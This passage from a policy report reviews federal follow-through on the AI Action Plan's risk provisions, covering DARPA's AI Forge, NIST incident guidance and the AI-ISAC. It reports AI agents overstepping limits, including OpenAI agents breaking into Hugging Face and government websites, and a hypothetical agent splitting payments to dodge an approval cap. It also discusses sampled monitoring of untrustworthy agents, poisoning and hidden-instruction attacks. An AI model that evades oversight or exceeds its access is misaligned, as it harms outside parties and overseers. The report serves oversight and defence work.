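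In December 2025, alongside a major AI research conference in San Diego, CAISI hosted its foreign counterparts, companies and technical organizations to discuss automated evaluations. NIST described a preliminary consensus from the meeting, and the international network published a list of practices and open questions. The topic was very close to the subject of this section, but the meeting was international, and it is unclear how many federal agencies took part.

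CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a task force on national security testing. Its listed members include DOE, the Department of Defense, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, but no outside researchers.

For this bullet, NIST's March briefing cited a series of public webinars run by its Information Technology Laboratory. The March webinar, on international AI standards, had more than 1,700 registrants, and the April one, on measuring systems of AI agents, had more than 1,000. When NIST quoted the plan's bullet on the webinar slide, it left out the words that specify the frequency, CAISI's role and the intended audience. NIST may have been saving space, but a webinar run by a part of NIST other than CAISI doesn't meet the requirements it left out.

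This bullet has been partly carried out. CAISI has met fairly often with people who build evaluations, but there is no public sign of a regular meeting where agencies and researchers, such as the benefits office, the tax agency and a university laboratory, could share what they have learned.

### Testbeds

The plan called for DOE and NSF to invest in testbeds, which are places to try out a system under realistic but controlled conditions. A testbed might be a farm where engineers can run a driverless tractor without endangering anyone. According to the Wilson Center's audit, NSF has funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems. The audit doesn't give a total.

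The audit gives a figure for a related project, a $400 million national network of laboratories that scientists can program remotely. NSF is providing $380 million and philanthropists at least $20 million. That money does not count as spending on testbeds for AI systems, because the plan recommended automated laboratories in a separate bullet, under "Invest in AI-Enabled Science", and their purpose is to run experiments faster. The testbed bullet has been at least partly carried out, but it is unclear how much DOE has spent on it.

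Whether the testbeds will reduce risk depends on how people use them. The plan says researchers should use these secure, real-world settings to build prototypes and "translate them to the market". A company might use a farm testbed to show buyers that an autonomous tractor can plow a field, while a safety researcher would want to know what the tractor does when a child runs in front of it or mud covers a camera. The same farm can serve both purposes, but safety tests cost money and may produce embarrassing results, so companies are unlikely to run or publish many of them unless doing so is a condition of their funding.

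The testbeds will probably do more to speed up the use of AI than to measure its dangers, given the plan's wording and the emphasis on adoption in its other sections. NSF could change that at little expense by requiring grantees to report failures in a common format.

### The AI Consortium

In 2023, before the plan, NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organizations. On May 29, 2026, ten months after the plan came out, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its goals to include innovation and adoption, and invited new members. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August (NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*).

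NIST set up six task groups. One is drafting standards for testing AI, another is making templates for documenting models and datasets, and a third is looking for gaps in evaluation methods. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. By October, another group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents was commenting on NIST's incident guidance (Executive Gov).

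NIST has convened the consortium, as the plan recommended. The plan influenced this step, since the consortium's new mission repeats the plan's language about a new measurement science almost word for word, and NIST could have left the old group as it was. NIST overstates the plan's role when it describes the work as "mandated by" the plan, which mandates nothing. It also cites a 2020 statute and Trump's January 2025 order.

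The new measurement science will take longer, and outsiders may find its progress hard to follow. Members can describe their role in public only in a statement written by NIST, and they must clear opinion articles with the agency first. These rules stop companies from using membership as an endorsement of their products, but they also mean that if a task group stalls, the public will probably have to learn about it from NIST.

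## Was the interpretability and robustness research program launched?

The program was launched on June 1, 2026, when DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced AI Forge, which they run in close collaboration with CAISI. The plan had named the same three agencies and the same three subjects: interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. AI Forge carries out the main recommendation under this heading, and the plan deserves much of the credit. But as of late November, there was no public sign that the program had funded any research.

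The White House wants breakthroughs that would let the military and intelligence agencies use AI systems "to their fullest potential", because unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake. It treats poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to using it, and doesn't suggest that agencies wait until they understand it better.

### The three fields

Suppose the Army has an AI agent that orders spare parts for helicopters, and it orders 40 rotor blades for a unit that normally needs four. Interpretability research would help the Army find out why. A control measure would stop the agent from sending any order above $10,000 until an officer approved it. Adversarial robustness would matter if a supplier hid an instruction in its online catalog for AI agents to buy only from that supplier. A robust agent would ignore the instruction.

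DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), uses "AI control" more broadly, to mean techniques that make a system reliably do what people intend. By that definition, control includes both limiting what a model can do and training it to stop and ask for guidance when it is unsure.

### What DARPA wants researchers to solve

The guide lists 15 challenges, five in each field. They draw on a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA plans to update the list every six months.

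The first interpretability challenge is to identify which patterns of activity inside a model cause its behavior. A researcher might find that a pattern associated with desert deployments is strong whenever the parts agent orders too much. To test whether this correlation is causal, she could suppress the pattern and rerun the request. If the order falls from 40 blades to four, the pattern probably helped cause the mistake. If the agent still orders 40, the cause lies elsewhere. Even a positive result needs checking, because suppressing the pattern may disrupt something else the model depends on. DARPA wants such tests to become reliable enough for an operator to predict what a model will do under stress.

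The table applies some of the other challenges to the parts agent. The examples are invented.

| Challenge | How the problem could arise | What researchers might develop |
|---|---|---|
| Failures after a long series of steps | In March the agent reads "dozens" as single items and saves the error in its memory; in June it orders 12 times too much | Records and tests that trace the mistake back to March without access to the model's internals |
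| Provenance | Another AI system wrote part of the agent's latest update, and nobody knows what changed | Signed records of every component, and tests that compare the old version's behavior with the new one's |
| Intervention during operation | The agent starts placing orders nobody asked for | A monitor that withdraws its access to the purchasing system within seconds |
| Tampered training data | An attacker plants files that make the agent misbehave when it sees a certain part number | Training methods that limit the influence of any small set of files |
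| Systems of several agents | An attacker takes over one depot's agent, which then reports false stock levels to the others | Protocols that let the other agents detect and isolate it |
| Continual learning | Fake maintenance reports slowly change what the agent believes about how fast parts wear out | Ways to tell a false report from a real change, and to remove what the agent learned from it |

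Another control challenge is to build secure "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what an agent can do. DARPA wants designs that assume the agent may be untrustworthy. Checking every action takes too long. An officer who received 1,000 orders a day and spent five minutes on each would need 83 hours to get through one day's orders. DARPA therefore suggests that people approve high-stakes actions in advance and check only a sample of the rest.

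Suppose 20 of the 1,000 orders are for parts that a helicopter can't fly safely without. The officer approves those 20 beforehand and checks a random 50 of the other 980 afterwards, which takes just under six hours in total. If 2 percent of the routine orders are wrong, the chance that the day's sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

After three days the chance is about 95 percent, but by then the agent has sent nearly 60 bad orders. The Army could accept that if the orders are for bolts, but not if the actions are irreversible, so the hard part of the research is deciding which actions are high-stakes.

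DARPA justifies the program by saying that companies give these problems too little attention because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. That is convincing for some of the problems, such as stopping an agent from carrying information between classification levels. It is less convincing for hidden instructions and runaway agents, because any company that sells agents has to deal with those. The guide says that AI Forge should complement commercial work instead of duplicating it, but the program's managers will have to enforce this when they choose projects.

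The guide also "takes the position" that the benefits of continual learning in military operations outweigh the risks, and DARPA asks researchers to make that learning secure. A finding that a certain kind of system should not learn in the field would be useful, but DARPA did not request it.

For the second cycle, the organizers cut the list to nine challenges and added a fourth field, AI assurance, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the contractor that runs the program's online platform. Assurance means having enough evidence to justify trusting a system for a particular mission. One new control challenge deals with AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. In the first list, such systems were mainly something to evaluate or contain.

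### Money and progress

AI Forge gives its money to universities and military academies. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the process:

1. A university joins the forum, and a nonprofit, Riverside Research, sends it the call for proposals.
2. The university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge.
3. A governing council chooses which teams to invite to a "Pitch Day", and then which of them to fund.
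4. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winner.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including labor and overhead but not cloud computing or model access. The only known figure for the whole program is $40 million, from a press release by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The release, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, doesn't include the source of the money or the number of years it covers. If all $40 million went to projects of the maximum size, it would pay for 26.

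DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information, and 129 institutions had joined the forum by late August. The first cycle had closed by then with no active projects listed (GovSignals), which was to be expected so soon after the call. Three months later, the forum's home page still listed no awards and gave October 23, which had already passed, as the release date for the next schedule. Riverside Research notifies the universities directly, so it may have chosen winners without announcing them.

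Some of the terms could limit what the program achieves. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them. The lead researcher and any co-leads must be American citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. These rules are understandable for military research, but they will slow down laboratories with many foreign students. Twelve months is also a short time for the "fundamental breakthroughs" the plan called for, although teams can apply again in later cycles.

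The most important term for interpretability may be access to models. Applicants estimate how many "compute or model credits" they need. Credits normally buy a model's answers, but suppressing a pattern inside a model requires access to its internals. DARPA says university researchers will have access to frontier-scale models, but the companies' terms are not public. A team without access to a model's internals could study an open-weight model instead, but its findings would also need to hold for the closed models agencies are likely to buy.

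The program expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. If a team finds a good way to trace an agent's mistakes, a hospital or a bank could use it too.

### Why AI Forge counts and other programs don't

DARPA quotes the plan's bullet word for word in the guide as the source of AI Forge's priorities. Other evidence also suggests that the plan shaped the program, which the quotation alone would not prove. The guide draws on conversations with the people who wrote the plan, the workshop took place six months after the plan came out, and DARPA would be unlikely to choose the same three fields and two partners by chance. The plan's influence is much clearer here than in the DNA screening policy, which rested on an earlier presidential order. DARPA also announced the program within the twelve months that White House officials had allowed.

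DARPA already had programs on the reliability and security of AI when the plan came out, including AI Quantified and SABER. If DARPA had relabeled one of them as its response to the plan, that would have been weak evidence that the plan was carried out, because the program would have had the same researchers, budget and goals without it.

Two newer DARPA programs overlap with the plan's subjects but have no known connection to the bullet. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, which aims to combine machine learning with logical reasoning. DARPA considers most current systems weak on assurance, and hopes that logical proofs will let people verify what a combined system does (Daigle's *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (2026)). In June DARPA opened DICE, a program on resilient systems of many AI agents (Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)*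 (2026)). Both could produce results that serve the plan's purpose, but neither is known to involve CAISI or NSF.

The Energy Department has also funded AI research, mostly to speed up other sciences. In July 2026 it announced 278 awards under the Genesis Mission. UW–Madison won five of them, for projects on subjects such as fusion energy and the recovery of critical minerals. A project on how large models learn physics might produce findings on interpretability, but these awards don't amount to a research program on it.

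CAISI's role in AI Forge may depend on what happens to the center. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. DARPA and NSF could continue without the officials, but the program would have a weaker link to the people who test frontier models for the government.

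### What outside groups had asked for

When the plan appeared, several groups welcomed the research provision and asked for more. In the response from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the researcher Joe O'Brien asked for the DARPA program to take on more problems, such as interactions between multiple agents, and especially problems that industry neglects. AI Forge's first cycle included a challenge on defending groups of agents from manipulation, and the main justification for the program was neglect by industry. There is no evidence that DARPA was responding to O'Brien. The titles of the second cycle's challenges no longer mention multiple agents, though DICE covers the subject.

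The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* repeated requests the group had made before the plan came out. One was for shared benchmarks and an open collection of interpretability techniques. AI Forge partly meets this request, since its guide calls for rigorous benchmarks and its teams are supposed to share their work. Another was for research agreements under which AI companies and interpretability specialists would examine critical systems together. AI Forge includes companies in its forum, but it pays universities to do the research, and no company is known to have agreed to give them access to a deployed system.

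Its other request was that agencies favor interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses. AI Forge doesn't cover purchasing. This is a gap, because a buyer's preference would give companies a commercial reason to do the research that DARPA says they neglect. But there is a good argument for waiting. If nobody can yet explain a frontier model's decisions reliably, a strict rule would either exclude the best models or reward vendors for explanations that sound right but aren't. The guide warns about such "fluent but unfaithful" explanations.

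The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) argued that the partnership of DARPA, CAISI and NSF was a start but lacked the urgency and scale the problem demanded. The record so far mostly supports that criticism. The agencies took more than ten months to announce the program, and its $40 million is a fifth of the $200 million that the Department of War, according to the same press release, has set aside for laboratories that scientists can program remotely. But money is only useful if there are enough good teams to spend it, and a series of small, short projects is a sensible way to find them.

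### The strategic plan and the hackathon

AI Forge carries out only the first of the three bullets under this heading. This report gives the other two no status label because AI Forge doesn't show whether OSTP or other agencies have acted on them.

Under the second bullet, the new National AI R&D Strategic Plan should prioritize the same three fields. The strategic plan guides federal spending on AI research, so it could influence agencies that have no part in AI Forge. However, the White House also wants it to prioritize research on new ways of making AI more capable. If the strategic plan lists both as priorities without ranking them, an agency could spend everything on capability and still be following it. The bullet would have a practical effect only if the strategic plan or the President's budget gave agencies some idea of how much to spend on each.

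The third bullet calls for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. AI Forge's Pitch Day is not a hackathon, because teams present research proposals and don't test anything. A hackathon could also help the program find problems to work on. If students spent a weekend attacking the parts agent and half of them got it to order from a fake supplier, DARPA would have a good reason to add that problem to its next list of challenges. The organizers would need systems close to the ones agencies use, and permission to pass on what the students found.

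## Were federal teams prepared to respond to AI incidents?

Federal teams were prepared for ordinary cyberattacks, but much less prepared for AI systems that misbehave on their own. The plan has six recommendations on AI incidents and threats to AI systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, federal agencies had started work on three of them: guidance for response teams, advice to companies, and the AI-ISAC, a center for sharing threat information. By December 2026, agencies had partly carried out three of the six. There was no public sign of results on the other three, including the AI-ISAC.

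### How an AI incident differs from a break-in

Suppose a housing agency has an AI agent that pays its invoices. The agent runs on a vendor's servers, has its own login to the payment system, and needs human approval for any payment above $5,000. Staff discover that the agent has paid a fake $12,000 invoice in three parts, each below the limit.

If a thief had stolen a clerk's password, the response team would lock the account, find the infected computer and check what else the thief had reached. Here the login was valid, no computer was infected, and each payment looked normal. The team has at least three explanations to consider:

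| What may have happened | Where the evidence is | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster hid instructions to the agent in the invoice | The text the agent read | Screen incoming documents and limit what the agent will obey |
| A dishonest employee told the agent to split the payment | The employee's messages to the agent | Restrict who can instruct it |
| The agent split the payment by itself, because waiting for approval slowed it down | The vendor's record of the agent's steps | Restrict or retrain the agent, and make the payment system add up related payments |

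Raunak and Cihon (2026) divide incidents in a similar way in *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a NIST workshop. AI is the "object" of an attack in the first explanation and the "subject" in the other two, meaning that someone misused it or it malfunctioned.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes several practical difficulties that participants in that workshop described. Ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss a change in a model's behavior. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that has access to many services, so the team may have to cancel the agent's credentials instead. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the fault, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the housing agency's agent splits payments in one run out of 200, an investigator who replays the case 100 times has about a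 39 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once.

The agency also depends on its vendor, which holds much of the evidence and is probably the only party that can retrain the model. Workshop participants wanted contracts to state vendors' responsibilities and require vendors to report incidents.

### The state of the six recommendations

| Recommendation | What exists | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
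| Include AI in the standards, frameworks and kits of response teams | Ten voluntary practices for AI developers | October 16, 2026, after the incidents | Partly carried out |
| Revise CISA's playbooks for AI | No revised edition has appeared | None | No public sign |
| Encourage the sharing of AI vulnerability information | A request that developers report incidents and near-misses | October 16, 2026, after the incidents | Partly carried out |
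| Establish the AI-ISAC | A draft memo | February 2026 | No public sign of a launch |
| Issue guidance to companies | Joint advice on adopting AI agents, with later additions | From May 1, 2026, before the incidents | Partly carried out |
| Share AI vulnerabilities known to agencies with companies | A clearinghouse for a different kind of flaw | July 14, 2026 | No public sign |

Nothing in the table binds a company or an agency.

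### NIST's guidance for response teams

NIST began work on this recommendation with the workshop on May 14, 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. More than 400 people took part. Raunak and Cihon's slides quote the plan's bullet and label it "NIST Tasking", so the plan deserves credit for starting the work.

Response teams already had a general guide from NIST, Special Publication 800-61, which Nelson (2026) traces to 1991 in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. NIST last revised it in 2025, shortly before the plan came out, and now intends to update it for AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a "possible" Part B, to which it has not yet committed, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part A would help the housing agency if a fraudster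 had hidden instructions in the invoice, but the agency would need Part B if the agent had bypassed the approval limit by itself.

The guidance that NIST has finished is narrower. On October 16 it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They deal with what the three agencies call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits or escape human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe advice for five stages:

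- **Prepare:** give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions.
- **Detect:** define where an agent may go, and plant decoys that reveal when it has gone further.
- **Respond:** decide beforehand when to shut an agent down, and preserve the model and its surroundings for investigators.
- **Recover:** check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.
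- **Report:** meet any legal duty to report to CISA, and voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses.

The advice is sensible and more specific than most of the government's AI guidance. But its definition of a control incident excludes an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions, because the document counts those actions as instructed. To use the definition, the housing agency would have to find out why the agent split the payment before it could tell whether this was a control incident. An agency with only one purchased agent may need the vendor's help to do that.

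NIST described the practices as progress on the plan's recommendation, according to Executive Gov. But the agencies probably chose the subject because of the summer's incidents. In May, Raunak and Cihon had proposed work on malfunctions in general, with examples ranging from false answers to failures in critical infrastructure. Five months later, after agents had escaped during training and testing, the agencies published advice on such escapes.

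NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI would be useful to a wider range of organizations, but it was still a draft in August 2026, according to the publication page for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). Participants at a later workshop called for consistent AI terms and practical examples (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"*).

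The plan also mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that a response team takes to the site of an incident. There is no public sign that any agency has added tools for AI systems to these kits.

### CISA's playbooks

CISA wrote its two playbooks, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities, because a Biden executive order required it to create standard procedures for civilian agencies (CISA's *New Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*). They date from November 2021 and contain decision trees and step-by-step instructions, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Publishes Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021).

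There is no public sign that CISA has revised its playbooks for AI, or that it has required agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI, as the plan recommended. The delay affects other agencies too because, under the plan, they were supposed to update their own playbooks to match CISA's.

The consultation rule could matter a great deal in the first hours of an incident. The housing agency's security chief might see a valid login and three permitted payments and conclude that nobody had broken in. But the chief AI officer might know that the vendor had updated the model on Friday, which could explain the payments.

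A missing playbook slowed CISA's response to a May 2026 incident that did not involve AI. A researcher had found internal CISA access keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and the report finally reached CISA through a journalist. CISA then lost time writing a playbook for cloud incidents while responding, as it admitted in a blog post described in Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). An agency with no procedure for an AI incident would probably lose time in the same way.

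A separate CISA playbook does cover AI. CISA (2025) released it in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. It explains how companies and government can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents. CISA tested the ideas in two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, and promised regular updates. The playbook was useful preparation for the events of 2026, but it came out six months before the plan and doesn't require anyone to consult an AI officer.

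In October 2026 the council of federal security chiefs said it had formed a working group on governing AI security and was preparing its second governmentwide response exercise (MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*). If the exercise includes a misbehaving AI agent, it could show whether agencies know whom to call.

### Sharing information about weaknesses

Two of the plan's bullets are about sharing information on AI vulnerabilities. Under one, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office were to encourage such sharing as part of an existing executive order. The October practices do some of this, since the Defense Department's NSA and Homeland Security's CISA both signed them, asking developers to report incidents and near-misses. But an incident report doesn't always identify the underlying weakness, and the practices have no known connection to that executive order.

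The other bullet called for agencies to share the AI vulnerabilities they know about with the private sector. The closest program is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on July 14, 2026, under Trump's June order on AI security. Banks, utilities, AI companies and the government use it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice and to decide which to fix first (Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Participation is voluntary. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle distributes its findings through the platform CISA already uses for software flaws, much as the plan had suggested.

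However, Gold Eagle is for flaws that AI finds in software, whereas the plan's bullet concerns flaws in AI. The two overlap when the flaw is in the ordinary code around a model, but the housing agency's agent tends to evade approval limits because of its training, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. A useful warning to other customers would name the model version, the conditions under which it misbehaves and the restrictions that prevent the misbehavior.

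In March 2026, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a database of AI vulnerabilities modeled on the public catalog of software flaws, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST plans to study what AI-specific sharing and reporting would require.

### The AI-ISAC

An ISAC is an organization through which companies in one sector, such as water or finance, warn each other about threats. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the plan's AI-ISAC would be the first to deal with a technology instead of a sector. Joe O'Brien of IAPS had earlier argued for a "nervous system" inside the government for AI threats, and he welcomed the plan's provisions on incidents.

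On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the AI information-sharing center existed only as "a pre-decisional memo" moving through the government (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). He knew of no timeline. There is no public sign that the center has opened since.

Andersen said officials wanted to avoid copying what private groups already do. A private body in Florida had already launched in October 2025 under the name AI-ISAC (AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025)), the same name as the separate center that the plan asked Homeland Security to set up. In July 2026 CISA also created ANCHOR-CI, a framework for sharing information across critical infrastructure, which could be used to share warnings about AI as well as other information (Edwards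 (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

Avoiding duplication justifies a few months of design work, but it is a less convincing reason for having no center 16 months after the plan, especially since CISA and its partners set up Gold Eagle within weeks of a presidential order. CISA was also short of staff and leadership, and by May it had little influence on the White House's talks with technology companies about powerful new models (Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026)).

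Any such center would also depend on companies' willingness to share information. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that a 2015 law, which protects companies from some legal risks when they monitor for threats and share what they find, was due to expire in December 2026.

### Guidance for companies

On May 1, before the July attack, Homeland Security's CISA (2026) released guidance with the NSA and agencies from four allied countries on adopting AI agents carefully. The guidance recommends introducing agents gradually and keeping humans in charge. The housing agency might have noticed the split payments sooner if it had started the agent on small bills and reviewed every one.

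In October the same five countries' cyber agencies issued guidance on a newer threat. AI services usually charge by the token, and an attacker can flood a system with requests until its owner runs out of tokens or money. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that the agencies advise reserving capacity for cyber defense and incident response, and watching for sudden jumps in use. They also advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep a manual fallback in case the AI becomes unavailable.

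On November 30, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to speed up intrusions. It had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal and state agencies and critical infrastructure organizations, but it wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

The bullet has been partly carried out. Companies now have federal advice on adopting agents, and AI developers have advice on containing them. The plan also called for guidance on "remediating" AI-specific vulnerabilities, but a company whose own agent has gone wrong would find little advice on repairing it or deciding when it is safe to use again. The documents have no clear connection to the plan, and CISA might well have written them without it.

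### The incidents of July and September

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of the agents' abilities. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack took place on July 11–13, and the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in by then.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, the agents had used login details they found online to reach public Census Bureau data, and had copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to another website. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, found a failed attempt to get into the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

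The known damage was small. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials and no access to nonpublic SEC information (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026)). The Education Department said its checks found no effect on its website or databases (The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*). Transluce also saw uncontrolled activity on the sites of the Justice Department and several states, though it couldn't tie all of it to OpenAI.

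OpenAI said it had notified the federal agencies itself. It was reviewing its models' past activity and telling those affected as it went, and by late September it had contacted dozens of organizations (MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*). So the company whose agents caused the problem also decided what to look for and whom to tell, although independent researchers also found some cases. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

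Some AI incidents have gone undetected or unreported for more than two months. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August and told the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists other long delays. In one case, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

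The AI-ISAC could have shortened only part of these delays. Once a developer knows that its agents have been attacking websites, a sharing center can warn every member the same day so they can check their logs, but it can't warn them about attacks the developer hasn't noticed. Developers need better monitoring to catch those attacks. The October practices, which came three months after the Hugging Face attack, give advice on monitoring.

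Even those practices do little for victims. Writing in TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted about 30 reports from four AI companies of unauthorized actions during training or testing between July and October. About half of them affected an outside party. None of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He sells security services, but he is right about the gap. When an outside agent defaces a university's website, the university needs to know how to identify the agent's owner, what records to keep and whom to tell.

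### Whether existing cyber channels are enough

One can reasonably argue that the government doesn't need a separate system for AI incidents. If an intruder uses an agency's login details found online, the agency has to change them and check what the intruder saw, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. CISA's November warning supports this view, stating that AI attack tools "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, only their speed and scale. It recommends familiar measures such as stronger logins, prompt patching and practiced response plans (MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). A new center with its own forms and meetings could also take staff away from those basics. An AI-ISAC would not have fixed the unanswered emails and missing cloud playbook that caused CISA's trouble in May.

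The government has also strengthened the ordinary system in response to AI. In June CISA issued a binding directive requiring agencies to patch their most dangerous flaws in as little as three days (ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026)). In May the White House budget office issued new rules on the security logs agencies must keep. Agencies have produced no such requirements under the plan's six bullets.

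Faster attacks are an argument for more staff and automation in the existing system, but only a weak one for building another. The case for another system can draw on a statement in May by Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, that "traditional mechanisms" would not keep up with the number of flaws that AI was about to reveal (Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026)).

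A better argument is that the existing rules were written for intrusions, and some AI incidents don't involve an intruder. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that the federal information security law and NIST's response guide don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. NIST's workshop report also warned that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a think tank, argued in November 2025 that the government needed to build up its ability to contain significant AI incidents.

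OpenAI's experience supports them. The company first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Responders following ordinary practice could have closed the holes in the test system and declared the incident over. The models would have kept the same tendency and might have acted on it the next time they had internet access.

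So existing channels are probably good enough for most victims, if somebody tells them promptly. They are weaker at finding out why a model misbehaved and ensuring its other users hear about it. Slides from the NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a continuing exchange of such knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from a formal report to a designated authority. Under the October practices, developers can choose whether to formally report a model's behavior, unless it also counts as a cyber incident that the law requires them to report.

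CISA could fix part of this by revising its playbooks, as the plan proposed. It could add a few pages instructing response teams to ask early whether an AI system was involved, save the agent's records before the vendor deletes them, and call the chief AI officer and CAISI. The housing agency could use those pages right away, without waiting for an AI-ISAC or a new edition of NIST's guide.

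## Did anyone track, fund and staff the risk provisions?

Outside researchers tracked the plan, but the White House is not known to have published a progress report. DARPA has announced funding for one risk provision, the AI Forge research program. Several agencies responsible for the other provisions lost staff or leaders. Members of Congress proposed bills to make CAISI permanent, but none is known to have passed.

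### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center's auditors divided the plan into 103 recommendations and recorded where each one stood on August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7 percent |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52 percent |
| In progress | 9 | 9 percent |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32 percent |

The auditors gave credit only for progress that the public could verify. They counted a recommendation as completed when the administration had finished a public administrative output, whether or not it worked. Most of their evidence was documents and announcements, such as guidance, requests for information and calls for funding proposals. They found much less evidence that agencies had spent money, trained workers or improved what the government buys.

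The last category is the hardest to interpret. A recommendation could fall into it because an agency did nothing, because it worked in secret, or because the recommendation's wording is too vague to check. If an intelligence agency had hired 20 leading AI researchers without announcing it, an auditor checking the recommendation on recruitment couldn't tell that it had hired anyone.

The totals also give every recommendation equal weight, so renaming a consortium can count as much as requiring researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The auditors could fairly report some progress on most of the plan, but that doesn't mean there was progress on most of its risk provisions.

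Part of the audit is also out of date. In August the auditors correctly found that no government-wide framework with the enforcement the plan wanted had replaced the 2024 framework on DNA screening. The White House issued one ten weeks later. Their other biosecurity finding, that OSTP had not set up a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, still holds. The audit's assessment of model testing may now be too favorable. The auditors credited CAISI with an operating evaluation function, but by November the center had stopped publishing its test results.

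### Other attempts to keep track

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps an online tracker of the plan's main provisions. For each one, CSET (2025) lists who is responsible, which organizations support the work and what type of action the plan calls for. The tracker doesn't record what the responsible agencies did. CSET last updated the data on November 6, 2025, a year before the DNA screening policy.

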